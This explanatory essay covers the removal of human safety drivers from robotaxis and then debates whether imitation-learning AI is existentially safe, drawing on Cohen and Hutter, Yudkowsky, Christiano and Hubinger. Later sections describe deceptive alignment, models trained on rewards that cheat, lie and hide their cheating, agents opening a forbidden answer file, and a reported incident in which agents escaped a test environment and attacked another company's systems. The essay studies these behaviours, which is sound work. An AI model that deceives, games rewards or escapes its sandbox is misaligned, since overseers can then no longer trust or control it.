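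Handing over to a human when unsure works badly if many copies become unsure at once. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, but the requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. A post from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law and policy, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free one car before moving another.

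Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If a tenth of the cars had needed help at once, each worker would have had about four to handle.

### Robotaxis without safety drivers

Companies that build robotaxis also have to decide when the human safety driver can leave, though their software is not simply a copy of a human driver. By early December 2026, several American companies had removed the safety driver from at least some of their cars.

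| Company | Driving without a safety driver | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Public rides, with about 4,000 cars in 15 cities | Over 270 million driverless miles by June 2026 |
| Tesla | Public rides, including in Austin | Over 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October 2026 |
| Motional | Public rides in parts of Las Vegas from 2 December | Over a million self-driving miles in the city |
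| Nuro, with Uber and Lucid | Tests near San Francisco from November, without public riders | About a year of tests with safety drivers |

The size of Waymo's fleet comes from The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Tesla's change was gradual. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the company's Austin cars appeared to be operating on their own, but at least one still carried a safety monitor that month. Motional started with a handful of cars that run from noon to 10 p.m. (Dnistran, *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*). Nuro also tested driverless cars on a closed course and in simulation before it removed its safety drivers (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*).

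#### What the crash rates show

Direct evidence about a driverless car comes only after the driver has left. In early 2020, 5% to 10% of Waymo's rides in Phoenix were driverless, but by that September its cars there had covered only 65,000 miles without a safety driver. At the human crash rate reported in a later study, people would have had about 0.26 crashes over that distance, so even a crash-free record would have been weak evidence of safety. Waymo therefore had to rely on supervised driving, simulation and closed-course tests.

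Waymo limits the risk by removing people in stages. In July 2026, it announced that it would soon start driving without a specialist at the wheel in four new cities, at first carrying only employees. That month it was also testing a new type of vehicle with a specialist on board, although its older vehicles already drove without one. Waymo thus treats each new city and vehicle as a change of conditions that earlier results may not cover.

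The evidence is now much stronger. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a study of about 50 million driverless miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. The researchers counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

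Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. Its record in one city is therefore only a rough guide to its record in another.

Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million miles in five areas gives similar results, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars are new and full of expensive sensors, while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may largely reflect automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for judging the software, but less for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary car.

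Tesla reported no injuries in its 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on its rate is about one injury crash per million miles. Waymo's figures imply about 3.8 per million miles for human drivers in its areas and 0.7 for its own cars. The driving is probably not comparable, because Tesla's passenger service keeps to slow streets and car parks, and in half of its 43 reported robotaxi crashes the car was moving at 1 mile per hour or less beforehand. Tesla's record is therefore hardly evidence about highway driving. If the driving were comparable, the record would be good evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers, but it would not show that they are as safe as Waymo's.

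#### The people who remain

Waymo's cars still get help from remote workers after the safety driver leaves, but these workers don't watch the cars for trouble as a safety driver does. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) explains that a car requests advice when a situation is ambiguous, and its software keeps driving while it waits. The advice usually arrives within seconds, and the car can reject it.

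A remote worker's advice can be wrong, and the car may follow it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

Tesla's remote workers can drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles per hour. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* lists five collisions that followed such takeovers, including one with a metal fence at 8 miles per hour and one with a construction barrier at 9. A remote driver sees the road through cameras, with a delay, so taking over does not always make the car safer.

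All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote workers step in. Without that figure, their safety records are hard to interpret, because the crash rates measure the software and the remote staff together. A record made with a safety driver is misleading for much the same reason. If a company doubled its fleet without hiring more remote staff, the earlier rates might no longer apply.

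#### Back behind the wheel

A system can also perform well on average but badly in one kind of place. Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco and Los Angeles in May 2026 to improve how its cars respond to construction zones, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The incident with three cars in a construction zone followed in November. The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

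Waymo said that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the construction zones, so these incidents would not have raised its crash rate. California's regulator still called them an imminent hazard to public safety. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem. Kelety reports that Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its cities and continued its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

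## Is imitating people a safe way to build very capable AI?

A purchasing copy that goes wrong can ruin a company, but some researchers worry that an AI system far more capable than any person could escape human control and cause human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that this worry should not apply to systems that only imitate people. Both also helped design the copy that asks its teacher fewer questions over time.

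Their argument has five steps:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who gained such control would let humanity die out.
3. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore behave unlike any human, and would be easy to tell apart from one.
4. A very advanced imitator is hard to tell apart from a human.
5. So a very advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction.

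The first premise offers limited reassurance, because would-be conquerors may have failed only because they lacked the means. A fast copy running in thousands of places at once would have greater means. But few people would want the outcome in the second premise, however powerful they were.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which requires the copy to behave like a person in the situations its own actions lead to, including some that no person has ever faced. A close match on average isn't enough, because the copy could still occasionally cause a catastrophe that no person would.

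Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitation is likely to be safe. Training pushes an imitator towards human behaviour, so they expect anyone who predicts disaster to explain carefully how training would fail to produce that behaviour. They reply to six such explanations, most of which describe a part inside the imitator that gains control of its behaviour and uses it for other ends.

### Could an imitator contain a planner with its own goals?

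Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, supplied two of the explanations. In 2008 he pointed out that good prediction can require choosing what to attend to. Those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction, and nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. The part of the system that directs attention might therefore try to take control of humanity and everything people own.

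Cohen and Hutter answer that this part needs to estimate only how its choices affect the computation. Suppose it can examine either a manager's last ten decisions or the wording of the current request. To choose well, it has to estimate which will give the better prediction, but not how either choice would affect the outside world, where none of its past choices has had a visible effect. By Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, training should produce the narrower estimate.

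One might object that an imitator of people needs a detailed model of Earth, and Earth contains the computer it runs on. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a model covers only the choice the system actually makes. To compare choices, the system also needs a rule for what would follow from each choice it doesn't make, which adds complexity. How much it adds is disputed, and it may add less for an imitator trained on recent text, which describes how language models run and what their outputs have led to.

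Yudkowsky's other argument, from 2023, is that a system that can simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan. It might then discover that controlling people is the best way to reach its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy, and that predicting people doesn't require more relentless planning than that.

They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. Suppose the imitator works out how someone would get computers manufactured by sending emails and paying from a bank account. Its planning routine takes in a goal, the possible actions and their effects, and returns a list of emails and payments. Nothing happens until something else sends the emails, and imitating a person requires sending only what that person would send. Yudkowsky's argument shows that the imitator can plan, but not that its planning skill would acquire goals of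 its own.

David Krueger argues that an imitator trained on excellent human work might learn to do tasks as well as possible rather than as a human would, because the first rule is simpler. The best possible way to do almost anything might include taking control first. But the imitator has to fit all its training data, and Cohen and Hutter point out that a model that imitates people in most situations and optimizes in a few is more complicated than one that imitates people everywhere. Even the most painstaking human work, such as making ever smaller computer chips, looks nothing like taking over the world to guarantee success. The clones that flew more steadily than their pilots had fewer of the pilots' lapses, which is a much more modest kind of improvement.

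Christiano's argument, the strangest, is that a powerful predictor might consider many explanations of where its data came from. In one, intelligent beings in another world broadcast this exact record of human behaviour, hoping that a predictor somewhere would come to rely on their broadcasts. They could then broadcast a well-timed mistake that served their own interests.

Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to pick our world from all the worlds worth exploiting. They argue that an explanation that leaves out the beings and picks our world from the same range is simpler and accounts for the same record. The dispute is over which explanation is simpler, which is hard to measure. Christiano thinks his argument could be correct for the systems people will build, but not that it probably is.

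#### Deceptive alignment

A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues describes a danger closer to how engineers train neural networks. Training might produce a network that contains a planner with its own goal. If the planner could work out that bad predictions would lead training to alter it, it would imitate people well until engineers put the network to use, and then pursue its goal. This is called *deceptive alignment*. The deceptive network and an honest imitator would give the same answers during training, so error on held-out examples could not be used to tell them apart.

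Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples involve systems that learn from rewards, although Hubinger says the conclusion applies to every kind of training. They then argue that a model can predict people without the beliefs attributed to the planner, which would have to represent a lasting world where its answers change its own parameters and later affect events. Training favours a part of the network only if it improves the current prediction, and the computation ends with that prediction.

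They also doubt that the planner would persist through training. To imitate people well, the deceptive network must contain a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the planner only approves that part's answer, and a fixed "yes" would work equally well. Each round of training adjusts the network's parameters to make the recorded human action more likely, so it should gradually repurpose the planner's parameters for better imitation. The planner couldn't prevent this, because approval is its only acceptable choice, so it can't steer the adjustments.

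The planner and the imitating part might share the same parameters, in which case further training on imitation could degrade the planner. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If engineers stop training it on recordings, it gets worse at them as its parameters adapt to pictures. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. Training would also have to degrade the planner before engineers put the network to use, and they don't estimate how long that would take.

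### Getting beyond human ability

Even a perfect imitator would have roughly a person's abilities, plus whatever it gained from consistency and from combining many people's knowledge. By contrast, a program can master Go by playing against itself, without any human games to imitate.

Christiano proposed *iterated distillation and amplification* to exceed the abilities of the person being imitated while keeping the safety of imitation. In the amplification step, a person gets many copies as assistants, so that together they can do more than the person could alone. In the distillation step, a new copy is trained to reproduce their combined work quickly. The cycle then repeats, with the new copies as assistants.

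Suppose engineers have a copy of the purchasing manager, A₀, that can do anything the manager could do in a day. In the first round, the manager has to vet a large contract and divides the job among ten copies of A₀. For example, one reads the supplier's accounts, another checks the delivery terms, and a third looks for past disputes. The manager spends a day combining their answers, so the result takes 11 days' work in total. The engineers collect many such results and train a new model, A₁, to produce them directly.

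In the second round, the manager has to redesign the company's whole supplier network. The manager divides this into ten parts and gives each to a copy of A₁. The result represents 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 days' work, and engineers train A₂ to reproduce it. If nothing were lost in any round, the tenth round's result would represent more than 11 billion days' work.

Google DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero, improved in a similar way. A network suggested moves, a slower search used the suggestions to find better ones, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices. Yudkowsky objects that the rules of Go determine who won, whereas the people and copies in Christiano's scheme have to judge their own answers. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people would eventually reach good enough answers that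 way.

#### How small losses add up

Suppose A₀ makes mistakes the manager wouldn't have made on 1% of its tasks, and one wrong part spoils the whole result. If ten copies of A₀ each do one part, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of the combined results are wrong. A₁ learns to reproduce these results and adds its own 1% error rate, so it is wrong 10.5% of the time. Repeating the process with ten copies of A₁ produces A₂, which is wrong 67% of the time.

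The manager can limit the damage by checking the assistants' work. If the manager misses a share m of the wrong parts, and the current copy's error rate is e, then the next copy's error rate is about

0.01 + 10 × m × e,

as long as the result is small. If the manager catches 95% of the wrong parts, the error rate never rises above about 2%, however many rounds follow. If the manager catches 90%, it rises by about one percentage point a round. Below 90%, the rise gets faster with each round.

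So with ten assistants, the scheme needs a manager who catches more than nine in ten errors. That may be realistic in the first round, when each part is a day's work. By the third round, each part represents 111 days' work, and the manager still has one day to check all ten parts.

### What does an imperfect copy have to keep?

In a written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky doubted that amplification would preserve good intentions. He used the philosopher John Searle's *Chinese room*, in which someone who doesn't know Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. That person could not use the room to order the meal they wanted. Similarly, thousands of well-meaning people who each handled a small piece of a problem might carry out a process that none of them understood, and their intentions would not affect what it did.

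Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system of trustworthy parts must be trustworthy. In his view, a system becomes dangerous when something in it searches hard for the wrong thing. He hopes to start with weak copies that don't do this and combine them without introducing such a search. He thinks he and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how far people can break hard thinking into small pieces, and proposed settling this with experiments on simple tasks.

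Yudkowsky also objects to distillation, because he thinks copying a person exactly takes more ability than outdoing them. It is harder to build a program that a scholar could not tell from the Go master Shusaku than one that would beat him. A system able to copy a whole person exactly would already be extremely powerful, and its builders would need some other reason to trust it. He does accept that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, and he considers this an advantage over training a system to maximise a person's approval.

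An inexact copy of a person is easier to build than an exact one, but its safety depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano that was slightly less intelligent and otherwise identical. He would not trust a copy just because people can't tell it apart from a person, since it could still differ in ways they can't detect. He gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also uses the computer's memory in a way that sends out mobile phone signals, which someone who checked only the cubes would not notice.

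Christiano agrees that nobody can rely on perfect imitation. He expects the copies to make mistakes in many areas, and wants to train them so that a less able copy is less useful but not dangerous. Another researcher who debated this with him summarised his position as requiring only that the copies be competent enough to help, able to avoid catastrophes, and *corrigible*, which roughly means willing to let people correct them. A copy of the purchasing manager could lose the manager's sense of humour and taste in office chairs and still meet this standard.

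The two of them tested the idea by imagining people as the imperfect assistants, trying their hardest to help some aliens without causing a disaster. The researcher at first doubted that this would work, because people might miss countless important details of alien life. The researcher later became more hopeful, reasoning that there are not many ways to cause an outright catastrophe and that most are easy to recognise in advance.

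Christiano still needs a way to find harms that people can't see. He suggests using a more capable overseer with access to the copy's inner workings and searching for situations in which the copy would behave badly, but he calls both hard problems. He had also considered training a huge number of different predictors and consulting real people where the predictors disagreed, much as Cohen and colleagues' copy does, but he later became pessimistic about this. He also thinks any method that runs even ten times slower than its competitors is almost certain to fail.

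The safety of this approach therefore depends largely on how closely training must match the goal of a helpful, correctable assistant. If many rough approximations are good enough, people can find the flaws left by one round of training and fix them in the next. If only a narrow range will do, each distillation risks falling outside it, and an assistant that no longer accepts correction is hard to fix.

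### When the best imitation is failure

Christiano argues against imitation in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. He grants that a perfect copy has a simple and robust advantage, because it never does anything its user wouldn't do. But this advantage doesn't necessarily extend to a copy that can't do what its user does.

Suppose a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. Christiano points out that, by many natural measures of likeness, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time.

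The robot can never succeed quickly, so its behaviour matches the person's only when both fail. The chance of this is highest, at 5%, if the robot always fails. The KL divergence weighted by the robot's behaviour is then ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats, but it is infinite if the robot ever succeeds slowly, because the person never does that. Total variation is 0.95 whether the robot always fails or succeeds slowly 95% of the time, so it doesn't favour the useful robot.

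The robot lacks its teacher's speed, so it should stack the blocks slowly, which the teacher never does. The copy in the two-door game had the same problem because it lacked the teacher's information.

Christiano has said he was thinking mainly of copies trained on an amplified teacher. A₂'s teacher is a manager whose assistants have done months of work. If A₂ can't match that work, it might copy the easy parts, such as a report's length and confident tone, and leave out the checks behind the report's conclusions.

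One alternative is to train the copy to maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably score slow stacking above quick failure. But a copy trained this way tends to learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. Christiano called this alternative sensible and the only one that researchers really understood at the time, but he also wanted to keep trying to fix direct imitation because maximisation has its own problems.

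Hubinger has argued for using imitation at this step, rather than training models to maximise approval. With perfect copies, repeated imitation would amount to a very large team of people, and we can at least reason about how such a team would behave. Repeatedly maximising approval would fill the team with systems that search for whatever answers people like best, and those answers are much harder to predict. Other researchers doubt that the team of copies could solve many hard problems without searching in the same way, which would bring back the original danger.

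### Current models are only partly imitators

Developers build today's leading models in two stages. As Booth explains in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, they first teach a model to predict words, then set it tasks ranging from maths puzzles to web surfing and reward it only when it succeeds. The first stage is imitation, mostly of human writing. In the second, the reward doesn't depend on how the model completed the task, so a shortcut can earn the same reward as honest work.

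The argument that imitation is safe covers at most the first stage of training. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term, and they consider such agents a serious threat to humanity. In the second stage, training no longer penalises a model for behaving unlike a person if the behaviour earns a reward. Developers can limit how far the model moves from its starting point, but this is a weak defence against rare disasters.

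Booth describes an experiment by the AI company Goodfire that shows how quickly rewards can override instructions. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Models given ordinary rewards for success learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire's own method, which uses signals from inside the model to penalise cheating, made them open it far less often, but the company has tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

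Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto. In the published version, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion, with no quantitative model behind it.

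His reasons concern rewards rather than imitation. According to the summary published with the lectures, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports his example of agents that respond to penalties for cheating by hiding it better. Such an agent may come to treat the rules and the people who impose them as obstacles.

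Christiano also discussed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fakti.bg reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The published summary of the lectures compares the incident to an attempted takeover, but says the agents lacked the ambition to take over fully and did not treat people as obstacles.

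A model can still sound like a helpful person after the second stage. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a model that apologises and seems eager to obey does not control the part that writes code. He compares the first part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted good relations with the Soviet Union and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky bases this on his own use of two leading models from August 2026, not a controlled experiment. But if he is right, friendly conversation is poor evidence that a model will act as a friendly person would.

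Models differ widely in how often they cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, and several other companies' models more than 10%. Training by reward therefore doesn't have to produce frequent cheating. But Gray Swan warns that agents get such chances many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances.

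In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says training AI with human feedback is extremely difficult to scale and will probably break down at some point. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

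Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators restrict the spread of long-term planning agents without heavily burdening imitators. To apply this rule, regulators would have to examine a model's whole training, because a model that began by imitating people may since have spent months learning from rewards.
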